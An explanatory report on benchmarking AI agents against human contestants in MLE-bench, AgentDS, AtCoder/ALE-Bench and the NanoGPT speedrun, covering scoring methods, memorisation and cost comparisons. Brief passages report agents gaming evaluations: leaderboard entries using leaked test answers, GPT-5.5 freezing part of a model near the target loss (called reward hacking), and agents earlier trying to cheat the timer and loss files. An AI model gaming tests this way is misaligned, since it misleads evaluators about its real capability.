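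These checks can catch copying, but a model that had memorized which approach won would still pass them, so OpenAI ran two experiments on GPT-4o. In the first, it measured the underlying model's familiarity with each contest as the average probability the model assigned to the words of the contest page and the five most popular discussion posts. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. In the second, OpenAI rewrote all 75 contest descriptions to remove Kaggle's name and other clues. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

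The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The standard errors of the two rates are 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the difference has a standard error of √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 points. The data are compatible with a true fall of 2.4 points, more than a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The rewriting also disguised the contests poorly. In the rewritten version of a chemistry contest that OpenAI prints, the file and column names are unchanged, and a model that had read about the contest could easily recognise them.

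GPT-4o won few medals, so memorisation cannot have inflated its score much. OpenAI does not guarantee that this holds for later models, whose training data is more likely to include both the contests and the benchmark itself. The agents tested at launch won medals on contests from 2013 to 2022 but struggled on more recent ones. Memorised solutions could explain this pattern, but so could better tools for human competitors or, as OpenAI suggests, harder tasks. Live contests, such as those on the programming site AtCoder, largely avoid the problem of memorisation.

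### Altered tests and unequal time

The new test sets are another source of error. OpenAI checked that example submissions and gold-medal submissions score about as well on its versions as on the originals, and expects agents' scores to be comparable to human ones "especially on average". On single contests the match can be poor. One contest on brain tumours had 585 training cases, so holding out the usual 10% leaves about 59 for the test. With so few cases, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time would have a standard error of about six percentage points, enough to move it a long way on a crowded leaderboard. For a contest on reading ancient scrolls, the new test set is a single sample. Averaging over 75 contests reduces this error, but repeating the agent's run doesn't remove it, because every run is scored on the same test set.

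Some of the new test sets are faulty. The list of known issues in *MLE-bench*'s code repository includes four contests in which the files given to the agent reveal the test answers or make a near-perfect score trivial. In one, about requests for free pizza, a single column reveals the outcome. In a speech recognition contest, the same speakers can appear in both the training and the test data. OpenAI has postponed the repairs to a second version so that existing leaderboard entries stay comparable.

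Agents also get much less time than Kaggle contestants, who often have weeks or months. Contestants may also make up to five submissions a day and see their public leaderboard scores, which allows about 300 submissions over a two-month contest. MLE-bench's agents normally have 24 hours and cannot see leaderboard scores. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o 100 hours per contest instead, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Extra attempts helped more than extra time did, with OpenAI's o1-preview model winning a medal in 16.9% of single attempts and at least one medal in 34.1% of contests when given eight attempts at each. The 34.1% is a best-of-k score, which picks the best attempt using scores the agent could not see.

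Nobody knows how many hours the human competitors worked. A team that was on the leaderboard for three months may have spent two evenings or several hundred hours on its entry. A medal therefore can't be converted into an amount of human labour, though a RE-Bench result roughly can be.

### Medal rates since 2024

o1-preview with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle contests, had the best result at launch, 16.9%, and beat the median entrant in 29.4% of attempts. The scaffold mattered a lot at the time. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, the last two being general-purpose scaffolds.

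As of mid-April 2026, the benchmark's own leaderboard stood as follows, with the launch result in the last row (17.1% by the leaderboard's count):

| Agent | Main model | Date | Hours | Medal rate | Uses leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | Four models from three companies | February 2026 | 24 | 77.8% | Yes |
| LoongFlow | Gemini 3 Flash | February 2026 | 24 | 62.7% | Yes |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 12 | 61.3% | Not marked |
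| PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | January 2026 | 24 | 61.3% | Not marked |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | December 2025 | 24 | 59.6% | Not marked |
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 | 17.1% | Not marked |

OpenAI marks an entry when its developers say the agent uses leaked test answers. The four contests with known leaks make up 5.3% of the benchmark, so the leaks can account for at most 5.3 points of Disarray's 16-point lead over the best unmarked agents. They could account for all of LoongFlow's lead. MLEvolve's rate falls from 80% on the easiest contests to 42% on the hardest.

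Developers have since reported higher rates in their own papers. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 76.0% of the contests, 19 of them gold, from one run with 48 hours per contest. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.0% for its agent. It also reports a comparison run in which Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, won medals in 73.3% of the contests using Claude Opus 4.8 and no specialised research scaffold. The models for that run cost $38,370, compared with $3,054 for Praxist. Each figure comes from a single pass through the 75 contests, so the gap of five medals between Praxist and Claude Code could be largely luck. The gap in gold medals, 49 to 34, is less likely to be luck.

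A medal rate near 80% means an agent regularly matches results that only a minority of entrants achieved. OpenAI found nine people who had won medals in more than 75 Kaggle contests, and they took years to do it. But those people competed against contemporaries with similar tools, and most of them presumably chose which contests to enter.

The benchmark can still separate leading agents, at least on runs whose details are public. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored the released runs of 27 agents and found that only 10.8% beat the gold-medal mark. Scoring by medals separated the top ten agents into four statistically distinct groups. A finer score that gave credit for margins above gold separated them into only three, because extreme values in a few contests made the averages less precise.

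### AgentDS, a contest with new data

The AgentDS contest, which Luo and colleagues first reported in March 2026, avoids several of these problems. They held it in October 2025 on newly generated data, so the human teams used recent tools, no published solutions existed during the contest, and everyone faced the same test sets. However, the field was much smaller, with 29 teams.

GPT-4o ranked 14th even though its average quantile score was only 0.183 on a scale that goes up to 1.

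Both numbers follow from the zeros that teams got for challenges they skipped. The quantile score compares an entry only with the teams that submitted something for that challenge. In the first retail banking challenge, GPT-4o scored 0.316 and Claude Code 0.737. These are 6/19 and 14/19, so it seems that 19 teams took part and the other ten scored zero. GPT-4o beat six of the 19 teams that took part, but with the ten absent teams included, it was ahead of 16 of 29, or 55%.

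The effect is larger over the whole contest because the final score averages six industries. A team that won all three healthcare challenges and entered nothing else would score 1 in healthcare and 0 in the other five industries, for an average of 0.167. It would rank below GPT-4o, which could finish close to last in most challenges and still earn a small score in each. The median team averaged 0.156. GPT-4o's 14th place therefore mostly reflects its entry in nearly every challenge, and 0.183 is a better measure of the quality of its work.

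The same correction applies to stronger agents. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.458 and ranked 10th, ahead of 20 of the 29 teams (the 69th percentile), but in a typical challenge it beat slightly less than half of the teams that submitted. It did best in manufacturing (0.573), retail banking (0.553) and food production (0.532). It scored 0.450 in commerce, and its overall average implies that its scores in healthcare and insurance averaged about 0.32.

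The best human team, which could use AI tools, averaged 0.860. Its lowest score in any industry was 0.740, well above Claude Code's highest. No agent reached the top quarter of the field, and Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential. Several teams reported that they had tried fully autonomous agents and gone back to directing the AI themselves.

The contest's design limits how widely this conclusion applies. Luo and colleagues built the challenges so that standard methods would do poorly. They hid useful information in images, documents and other files, then checked that a standard model trained on the main table alone fell short. The agents had ten minutes per challenge, while the teams had ten days. The agents mostly relied on standard methods and made little use of the extra files.

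Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the company that makes MorphMind, the top-ranked agent. MorphMind leads Claude Code by only 0.05 when both use the same underlying model, so an independent repetition could reverse their order.

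## Agents in AtCoder's optimisation contests

AtCoder, a Japanese site that runs programming contests, allows a tighter comparison between agents and people than Kaggle, whose leaderboards don't show how long people worked. In AtCoder's short heuristic contests, everyone gets the same new problem at the same time and has about four hours to work on it. Nobody can compute the best possible answer in a reasonable time, so entrants write programs that search for good answers, and keep improving those programs to raise their scores.

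In a contest from November 2021, for example, the program receives 1,000 food delivery orders, chooses 50 of them and plans a route that visits each restaurant before its customer. A route of length T earns 10⁸ / (1,000 + T) points, so a length of 9,000 earns 10,000 points and a length of 4,000 earns 20,000. AtCoder adds up the points from 100 different sets of orders.

AtCoder also runs long contests, which last one to two weeks. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 1,000 people usually enter each one. All submitted programs run under the same limits, usually 2 to 10 seconds per test case. An agent therefore can't score higher by submitting a program that needs more computing time than a person's program is allowed, although it can use far more resources to write it. The entrants probably still include some people who hardly tried, because a poor result does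 little harm to their AtCoder rating.

### From a score to a performance rating

ALE-Bench is a benchmark of 40 past AtCoder contests, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI together with AtCoder. The agent can test its program any number of times but submits it only once. The benchmark then runs the program on the original contest's hidden test cases and finds where the score would have ranked among the human entrants.

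ALE-Bench converts the agent's rank into a "performance", a number that usually lies between 0 and 3,500. AtCoder calculates performance much as chess organisations calculate ratings, so it depends on the strength of the other contestants as well as the rank. ALE-Bench looks up the performance for the agent's rank and interpolates where ties have left a gap. An agent ranked halfway between people with performances of 2,000 and 1,980 gets 1,990.

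An agent's rank among human contestants depends on whether its 40 performances are averaged or combined using AtCoder's own rating formula. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, averaged 1,520 when it could refine its programs for four hours per problem, which put it in the top 22.3%. AtCoder's formula gave it a rating of 2,104 for the same performances, which put it in the top 11.8%.

AtCoder's rating formula rewards high scores without penalising low ones, because AtCoder wants people to take risks and submit even weak entries. This favours an agent with uneven results. People rated between 2,050 and 2,150 reached a performance of 1,600 in 56.2% of their contests, but o4-mini-high did so in only 32.5%, about as often as people rated between 1,600 and 1,700. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating AI systems by their average performance.

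Agents had four hours per problem in every contest, while people in the long contests had between 199 and 367 hours. Sakana AI's own agent, ALE-Agent, averaged 2,285 on five short contests and 1,474 on five long ones. Imajuku and colleagues suggest that agents can't yet match the more sophisticated solutions that people devise over weeks, but the difference in time could explain much of the gap.

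Agents also make many more attempts. o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs per problem and ALE-Agent about 1,000. In the basic setting for the public results in Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2026), the model writes 15 solutions and the one with the median score on local tests counts, which is a more cautious method than best-of-k.

Memorisation seems to have been a small problem in 2025. The models did no worse on contests held after their training data ended. A contest organiser also read all 12 programs from four-hour runs that reached a performance of 2,000 and found no sign of copying.

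### Results in live contests

The main entries by AI agents in live contests so far are:

| Contest | Agent | Rank | Human field | Time | Models and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC046, 2025 | ALE-Agent | 154th | About 1,000, open entry | 4 hours | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| AHC047, May 2025 | ALE-Agent | 21st | More than 1,000, open entry | 4 hours | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| World Tour Finals, July 2025 | OpenAI model | 2nd | 12 invited finalists | 10 hours | Not given |
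| AHC058, December 2025 | ALE-Agent | 1st | 804, open entry | 4 hours | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about $1,300 |
| World Tour Finals, July 2026 | OpenAI model | 1st | Invited finalists | 2 days | Not given |

ALE-Agent placed 21st in an open field, at about the 98th percentile. OpenAI's entry came second in 2025, beating 11 of 12 people, which put it only at the 92nd percentile. It was still by far the stronger result, because it competed against finalists whom Tom's Hardware's *Polish programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon* describes as 12 of the world's top-ranked programmers.

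The winner, Przemysław Dębiak, scored about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) puts the margin at about 9.5%. The model ran without human help. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, did not identify the model, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

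ALE-Agent won the open contest AHC058, but other entrants have better overall records. Sakana AI calculated that the agent's results across all its contests, including that win, would give it a rating of 2,592, or 66th place among active users. One of the people in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) had a rating of 3,281.

A contest consists of a single problem, so a rank also depends on how well that problem suits the agent. ALE-Agent does best with simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to a solution and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. In AHC058, where the task was to plan the production of machines that build other machines, the agent combined this method with moves that rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models. He was "stunned" by the agent's win, though he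 still thought people reasoned more accurately about the first stage of the solution.

The agent made 4,773 calls to language models during those four hours, or one every three seconds. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* estimates that a person revises their code at most a dozen times in a contest of this length.

People had more time in the 2026 final. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), entrants worked on one problem over two days and had to wait at least five minutes between submissions. AtCoder then ranked them by running their last valid submission on new test inputs, so an entrant could gain little from a program that happened to suit the provisional tests.

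The organisers also chose a problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI's model still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict.

OpenAI also won the separate algorithm division, where answers are either right or wrong, by solving all five problems in seven hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee described that system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold for using more computing power. The system had no internet access.

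### AI use by human entrants

The people in these contests sometimes used AI. In rules published that June, AtCoder (2025) welcomed the use of AI for ideas, code and bug fixes, but banned entrants from having AI automatically generate many programs and pick the best. *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* explains that research had shown this method to be extremely powerful in short contests.

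ALE-Agent automates trial and error, and it entered AHC058 with special permission. It finished first, ahead of 804 people who were allowed to ask a chatbot for help but not to automate their own trial and error. The result therefore doesn't show how it would have done against people free to run their own agents.

The reference group has since changed again. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans generative AI in short contests from August 29, 2026, except for translation and simple code completion. AtCoder was concerned that entrants could gain an advantage by paying for better models and more attempts. The ban probably lowers human scores, so an agent could rank higher after that date without having improved.

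AtCoder plans to split its long contests into two divisions, one for people working without AI and one for people using it. If both divisions get the same problem, an evaluator could rank an agent against each group separately.

### Grading against the median human

Many agent benchmarks record only whether an agent passed each task. Dong and colleagues used ALE-Bench to measure how much information this loses. They took released runs of 145 models on the 40 problems, scored them in several ways, and checked how well each method separated the ten best models.

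The researchers sorted the models into tiers. Going down the ranking, a model starts a new tier if it is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. By average performance, ALE-Bench's official measure, the top ten models formed three tiers. When the researchers instead counted a run as a pass if it matched the median human entrant, all ten fell into one tier. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, so this measure could barely distinguish them.

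Across all 145 models, 47.8% of runs beat the median human, and a pass mark at the median scores all of these runs the same. Partial credit for runs below the median still left the top ten in a single tier. When Dong and colleagues kept pass/fail below the median and gave extra credit only above it, all three tiers reappeared. Almost all the information lost by using the pass mark was therefore about differences between runs above the median.

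With only 40 problems, the evidence for a third tier is weak. But when the researchers resampled the problems, their graded score produced at least two tiers 99.6% of the time, while pass/fail scoring produced only one tier every time.

Scoring results only as correct or incorrect can be misleading. Stanford AIMS Lab published a version of the data scored this way, in which o4-mini-high gets 0.98, slightly above the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.97.

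A higher pass mark helps separate the best models but makes it harder to tell weaker ones apart. With the contest winner as the standard, the best recent models split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every problem. A pass mark chosen to separate those older models put the ten best recent ones back into one tier.

Graded credit had mixed results on other benchmarks. On AlgoTune, which tests making numerical programs faster, it split the top ten into three tiers instead of two. On SWE-fficiency, which asks agents to speed up real software, it did no better than pass/fail scoring. It added little on METR's task set because only 3.7% of runs beat the human reference. Credit for beating the reference is useful mainly when the leading agents already pass nearly everything.

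Pass/fail scoring can also be too coarse when no cap is involved. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software projects, the top ten agents are within 3.6 percentage points of each other and form one tier. Stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, an error much larger than the typical gap of 0.2 to 0.4 points between neighbouring agents. Giving extra credit for results above a reference would not correct this error.

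Dong and colleagues also reran 13 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which the test measures a quantity, such as runtime, but reports only whether it met a threshold. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail. On one task that all three always passed, Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9 times, compared with 1.3 times for the other two. Each model had only three attempts per task, so these runs are better evidence about single tasks than about which model is best overall.

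### The clipped log-ratio score

As an alternative to pass/fail, Dong and colleagues propose the following score for each task:

s = min(3, max(0, ln(J / J_base) / ln(J_ref / J_base)))

J is the agent's result, J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a good reference result. The baseline scores 0 and the reference scores 1. Invalid runs and results below the baseline also score 0, and the maximum score is 3. METR normalises runtimes in RE-Bench with the same logarithmic formula, but without the upper limit.

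On ALE-Bench, the baseline is the bottom-quartile human and the reference is the median human. Suppose these two people scored 1 million and 2 million points, and the best person scored 3.9 million:

| Agent's points | Pass/fail at the median | Capped at the median | Clipped log-ratio | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | Below 25 |
| 1.5 million | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 25 to 50 |
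| 2.2 million | 1 | 1 | 1.14 | Above 50 |
| 4 million | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 16 million | 1 | 1 | 3 | 100 |

For 4 million points, the score is ln(4) / ln(2) = 2. Each doubling of the points adds 1 to the score until it reaches 3, at 8 million points.

The logarithm follows from two requirements. First, the score should not depend on the unit of measurement, so it can depend only on the ratio x = J / J_base. Second, credit for successive improvements should add up. If one change doubles the result and another triples it, the sixfold gain should earn the sum of the credit for each. This means f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. But the second requirement is a choice. A company that saves a fixed sum for every second of runtime would want equal credit for equal savings in seconds.

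The upper limit stops a single task from dominating the average. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert solution is only 1.001 times as fast as the original code. Without a limit, an agent that doubled the speed would score ln(2) / ln(1.001), or about 693. The limit of 3 is a convention, and only 4% of ALE-Bench runs reach it.

The evaluator fixes the anchors J_base and J_ref at a stated date and does not move them as agents improve, so a score of 2 on a given task still means the same thing in later years. For runtimes, the evaluator reruns the baseline and reference programs on the current machine, so faster hardware does not count as progress by the agent.

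Dong and colleagues compared this score with the alternatives on older and newer models:

| Scoring method on ALE-Bench | Tiers among the ten best models released by the end of 2025 | Tiers among the ten best later models |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail at the median human | 1 | 1 |
| Pass/fail at the contest winner | 1 | 2 |
| Partial credit, capped at the median human | 2 | 1 |
| Linear score without a cap | 1 | 1 |
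| Log-ratio without a clip | 1 | 3 |
| Log-ratio clipped at 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Percentile among earlier models' runs | 2 | 2 |

The linear score did badly because a few problems dominated it. Scores on one ALE-Bench problem span four orders of magnitude, and 5% of the problems accounted for 79% of the total.

The percentile in the last row ranks models against other models, so it depends on which models are in the pool. Adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs. A percentile based on a stored human leaderboard does not change with the pool. ALE-Bench's official performance also comes from human ranks, and it separated the top ten into three tiers, as many as the log-ratio did. On these runs, ranking against people lost little information until the scores were cut off at the median.

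The log-ratio's main advantage over a human percentile is that it can separate agents that beat all the people, until their scores reach the clipping limit. These agents would all be at the 100th percentile. Like any normalised score, the log-ratio also works on tasks that few people have attempted.

However, the score no longer shows how many people the agent beat. An agent with a score of 2 could beat everyone in one contest and be only moderately good in another. The score also depends heavily on the anchors. The 9.5% margin in the 2025 final would be a difference of 0.50 in score if the reference result were 1.2 times the baseline, but only 0.04 if it were ten times the baseline.

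A percentile also stays the same however the organisers define their points, as long as better solutions still get more of them. The log-ratio can change even when the agent's program and rank do not. If the organisers gave everyone in the example an extra million points, the agent with 4 million would score ln(5/2) / ln(3/2), or 2.26 instead of 2. For measures with no natural zero, including many Kaggle metrics, Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a linear score with the same floor and upper limit.

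## Agents against the human record in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Unlike entrants in AtCoder's contests, who each write their own program for the same problem, speedrun entrants start from the current record's code and try to make it faster. An agent therefore competes with a single program that dozens of people have improved in turn.

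According to a copy of the contest's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, entrants must train a model with 124 million active parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to picking the next token (a word or part of a word) from about 27 equally likely options, since e^3.28 ≈ 27. Entrants may change almost anything else, including the architecture, the low-level code and the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text.

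From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adaptations of existing work made it another 3.0 times as fast, and ideas invented in the speedrun made it another 1.6 times as fast. Only one of the first 20 records came from an idea invented in the speedrun, compared with a third of the later ones.

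This history can't be used to calculate a single expert's percentile, because the 1.43 minutes is not one person's score, each contributor started from different code, and the history omits people who tried and failed. In *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a student at Yale describes how a team of three ran dozens of failed experiments before setting a record of 81.2 seconds, which improved on the previous record by 0.6 seconds.

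The official times are partly calculated, because the same code runs at slightly different speeds on different machines. In an example from METR, the official record was 86.10 seconds, but on a new contributor's machine the record code took 86.74 seconds and the new code took 86.22. The maintainer subtracted the 0.52-second difference from the old record and listed the new one as 85.58 seconds. Percentage improvements are therefore more reliable than the times.

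### Records credited to agents

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent and a human co-contributor. *Aster* (2026) gives the speedups from three of these agents as 0.9% for Locus, 1.3% for Hiverge and 1.6% for Aster, which cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. The fourth agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but notes that they resemble recent human ones. The developers did not disclose how much computing power the agents used. It's also unclear how many attempts failed and how much people directed the work.

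Evaluators have more control when they give an agent an old record and measure how much of the later progress it can recover. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* did this in 2025 with 19 records. It gave agents the previous record's code and, in some versions, hints about the next improvement. The best models then struggled to reproduce improvements that people had published.

### Prime Intellect's 153 runs

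In August 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, published *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which reported on 153 runs by agents built on 18 models. The runs used a separate track of the speedrun that counts training steps (updates of the model's parameters) instead of seconds. The architecture and data stay fixed, and entrants can change only the optimizer, its settings and the parameters' starting values.

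The agents started from a baseline that needs 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. "Percent closed" is the share of that 690-step gap that an agent removes:

percent closed = 100 × (3,290 − steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

An agent that gets down to 2,945 steps has closed 50% of the gap. This is a normalised score with the baseline at 0 and the human record at 100. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the best run for each model. The 24-hour percentages below come from the same formula:

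| Model | Steps at 24 hours | Closed at 24 hours | Final steps | Closed at the end | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 40.6% | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 35.5% | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 23.9% | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 15.9% | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 18.8% | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

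The final percentages come from runs of very different lengths. Fable 5 ran for three times as long as Opus 5, and at 24 hours it was only 35 steps ahead. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically differ by about 54 steps at that point, so the 24-hour results don't show which model is better. But Prime Intellect finds that both lead the other models, whether it compares them at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal output tokens.

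The results also benefit from a form of best-of-k, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about 24 hours and continued the most promising one. If run results follow a normal distribution, an average difference of 54 steps between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 48. The best of three runs would then be about 41 steps ahead of the average run, which is equivalent to six percentage points of the gap.

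The scaffold seems to matter less. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in Prime Intellect's scaffold and 2,974 in its developer's, a difference well within the usual spread. *Prime Agent* (2026), the paper on Prime Intellect's scaffold, also found that the scaffold had little effect on final records compared with the noise.

The human record used to calculate the percentage is uncertain. The contest had not yet accepted the claimed record of 2,600 steps. It had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter check. If the human record also needed 40 more steps under that check, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap. The human record had also fallen quickly, from 2,990 steps in mid-May. Measured against that earlier record, Fable 5 would have closed 188% of the gap. The 2,600-step record may also have drawn on agents' work, since Prime Intellect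 published its earlier agents' logs and settings in May.

Those earlier agents show how much access to other people's work can matter. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could read human entries online. They reached 2,930 and 2,950 steps, both better than the human record at the time. On the August scale, GPT-5.5's result would have closed 49% of the gap, compared with the 8.1% it closed without internet access. Internet access doesn't explain the whole difference, because the May agents also had about two weeks, far more computing power and around 100 human interventions. But their best programs combined methods from human entries, and when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline.

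Prime Intellect again found no fundamentally new method in the August runs. Most models came up with similar ideas, and the stronger ones were better at testing them. They repeated experiments with borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under older settings, and removed components that no longer helped.

The loss varies from one training run to the next, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will see many apparent improvements by luck. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined 310 logged experiments from eight agent runs on the speedrun. Of the results that agents interpreted as improvements, only 16% truly beat the best result so far, yet the agents built on 91% of them in later experiments. To guard against lucky results, Prime Intellect accepted a result only if the average loss over eight training runs was below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the official 3.28. A program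 that was no better than the target would pass this check about once in a thousand tries.

### Pricing an improvement

Percent closed does not account for compute. Fable 5's best run used eight GPUs for 8.7 days, or about 1,670 GPU-hours, whereas human contributors often experiment on a single GPU. Comparing agents and humans over equal hours, as METR did in RE-Bench, would miss this difference.

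In July 2026 METR proposed comparing agents and people by money instead. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. METR measured this on the speedrun's main track, which is scored by training time in seconds.

METR first estimated the cost of human progress. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and produced a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1% speedup. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from the code and discussions, which gave 10 hours per 1%. The model's estimates were too low for the six records with known hours, so METR multiplied them by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, that is $2,400,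 which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR left out the contributors' computing costs because they were small. One of the two spent about $3,000 on computing for 18 records, or about $170 each, while 24 hours of work per record would cost $3,600. METR also left out the roughly 500 hours that the same contributor spent thinking and talking about ideas over the year, which is a more serious omission. Including them would add about 28 hours per record and more than double the cost of that person's work.

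METR counted both model usage and GPU rental as the agent's costs. It ran six models for up to five days and $10,000 each, starting from the record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent had 32 GPUs, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR then retested every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

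Let A(x) be the percentage speedup an agent has achieved after spending x dollars. A person would achieve x / 2,500 percent for the same money, so the horizon is the budget x at which

A(x) = x / 2,500

Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300. That budget pays for 22 hours of a person's work, which would be expected to make training 3,300 / 2,500 = 1.32% faster, saving about 1.1 seconds. The agent achieved the same speedup for the same money. With $10,000, a person would be expected to reach 4%, but Opus 4.8 reached only about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300, which corresponds to a 0.92% speedup.

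If each run found something new, an agent that beats people on a small budget could keep making progress by running again and again. This fails, according to METR, because agents can find only some kinds of improvement. METR compares them to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They work quickly at first, but a second picker of the same height finds little left.

This flattening also limits how much cheaper computing would help. Opus 4.8 never got much beyond 1.5%, so its horizon could not exceed 1.5 × $2,500 = $3,750 even if the experiments had been nearly free. If a future agent always makes at least as much progress as people do for the same money, the curves won't cross and the measure will no longer apply.

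Using the agent saves no money at the horizon, so METR also describes a "cost saving", the largest difference between what people would have charged for an improvement and what the agent spent on it. If an agent achieves a 0.8% improvement for $500 and people would need $2,000 to match it, the agent saves $1,500. A company would get the most value by using the agent until another dollar spent on people buys more progress than another dollar spent on the agent, and then switching to people.

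### How firm the dollar figures are

METR's results depend heavily on the price of human work. It recalculated the horizons for two other prices, and multiplying out gives the speedup at each horizon:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Speedup at that point | GPT-5.5 horizon | Speedup at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
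| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Lowering the human price from $2,500 to $1,000 per 1% cuts Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 27 and puts it behind GPT-5.5. Prices in between are plausible. METR's 95% interval for its correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which gives a range of about $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%, even without uncertainty about the wage. The $14,400 figure exceeds the nominal $10,000 budget, so it presumably depends on the agent's speedup staying flat.

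METR reports a single curve per model, and repeated runs varied a lot in Prime Intellect's test, so the gap between $3,300 and $2,300 is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 is the better optimiser. A clearer difference is that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no lasting progress.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and estimated that those worth accepting made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those changes, Opus 4.8's speedup was about 0.9%, and its horizon could be at most $2,250, compared with about $1,250 for GPT-5.5. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster method of loading training data but rejected its trick of freezing part of the model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. METR considers such changes a special case of reward hacking. It had already moved the timer and the loss calculation into files the agents couldn't edit, after agents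 tried to cheat in earlier versions.

METR concludes that agents working alone had so far done little for progress on the speedrun, because a few thousand dollars is small next to the roughly $250,000 of human work behind the records. This conclusion applies to the models METR tested, which did not include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out. Prime Intellect's results suggest that Fable 5 and Opus 5 would do better, but nobody has priced the human work on the optimizer track, so its step counts can't be converted into horizons. METR also did not measure people working with agents, which is how many researchers use them.

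### Known tricks

An agent may remember the speedrun's later records from its training data. METR first started agents from a November 2024 record, but Opus 4.7 openly applied "known speedrun improvements" from later records, so METR did not count those runs as evidence. METR then used a starting point from March 2026, which was more recent than the training data of every tested model except Opus 4.8. When METR asked, no model, including Opus 4.8, showed knowledge of later records.

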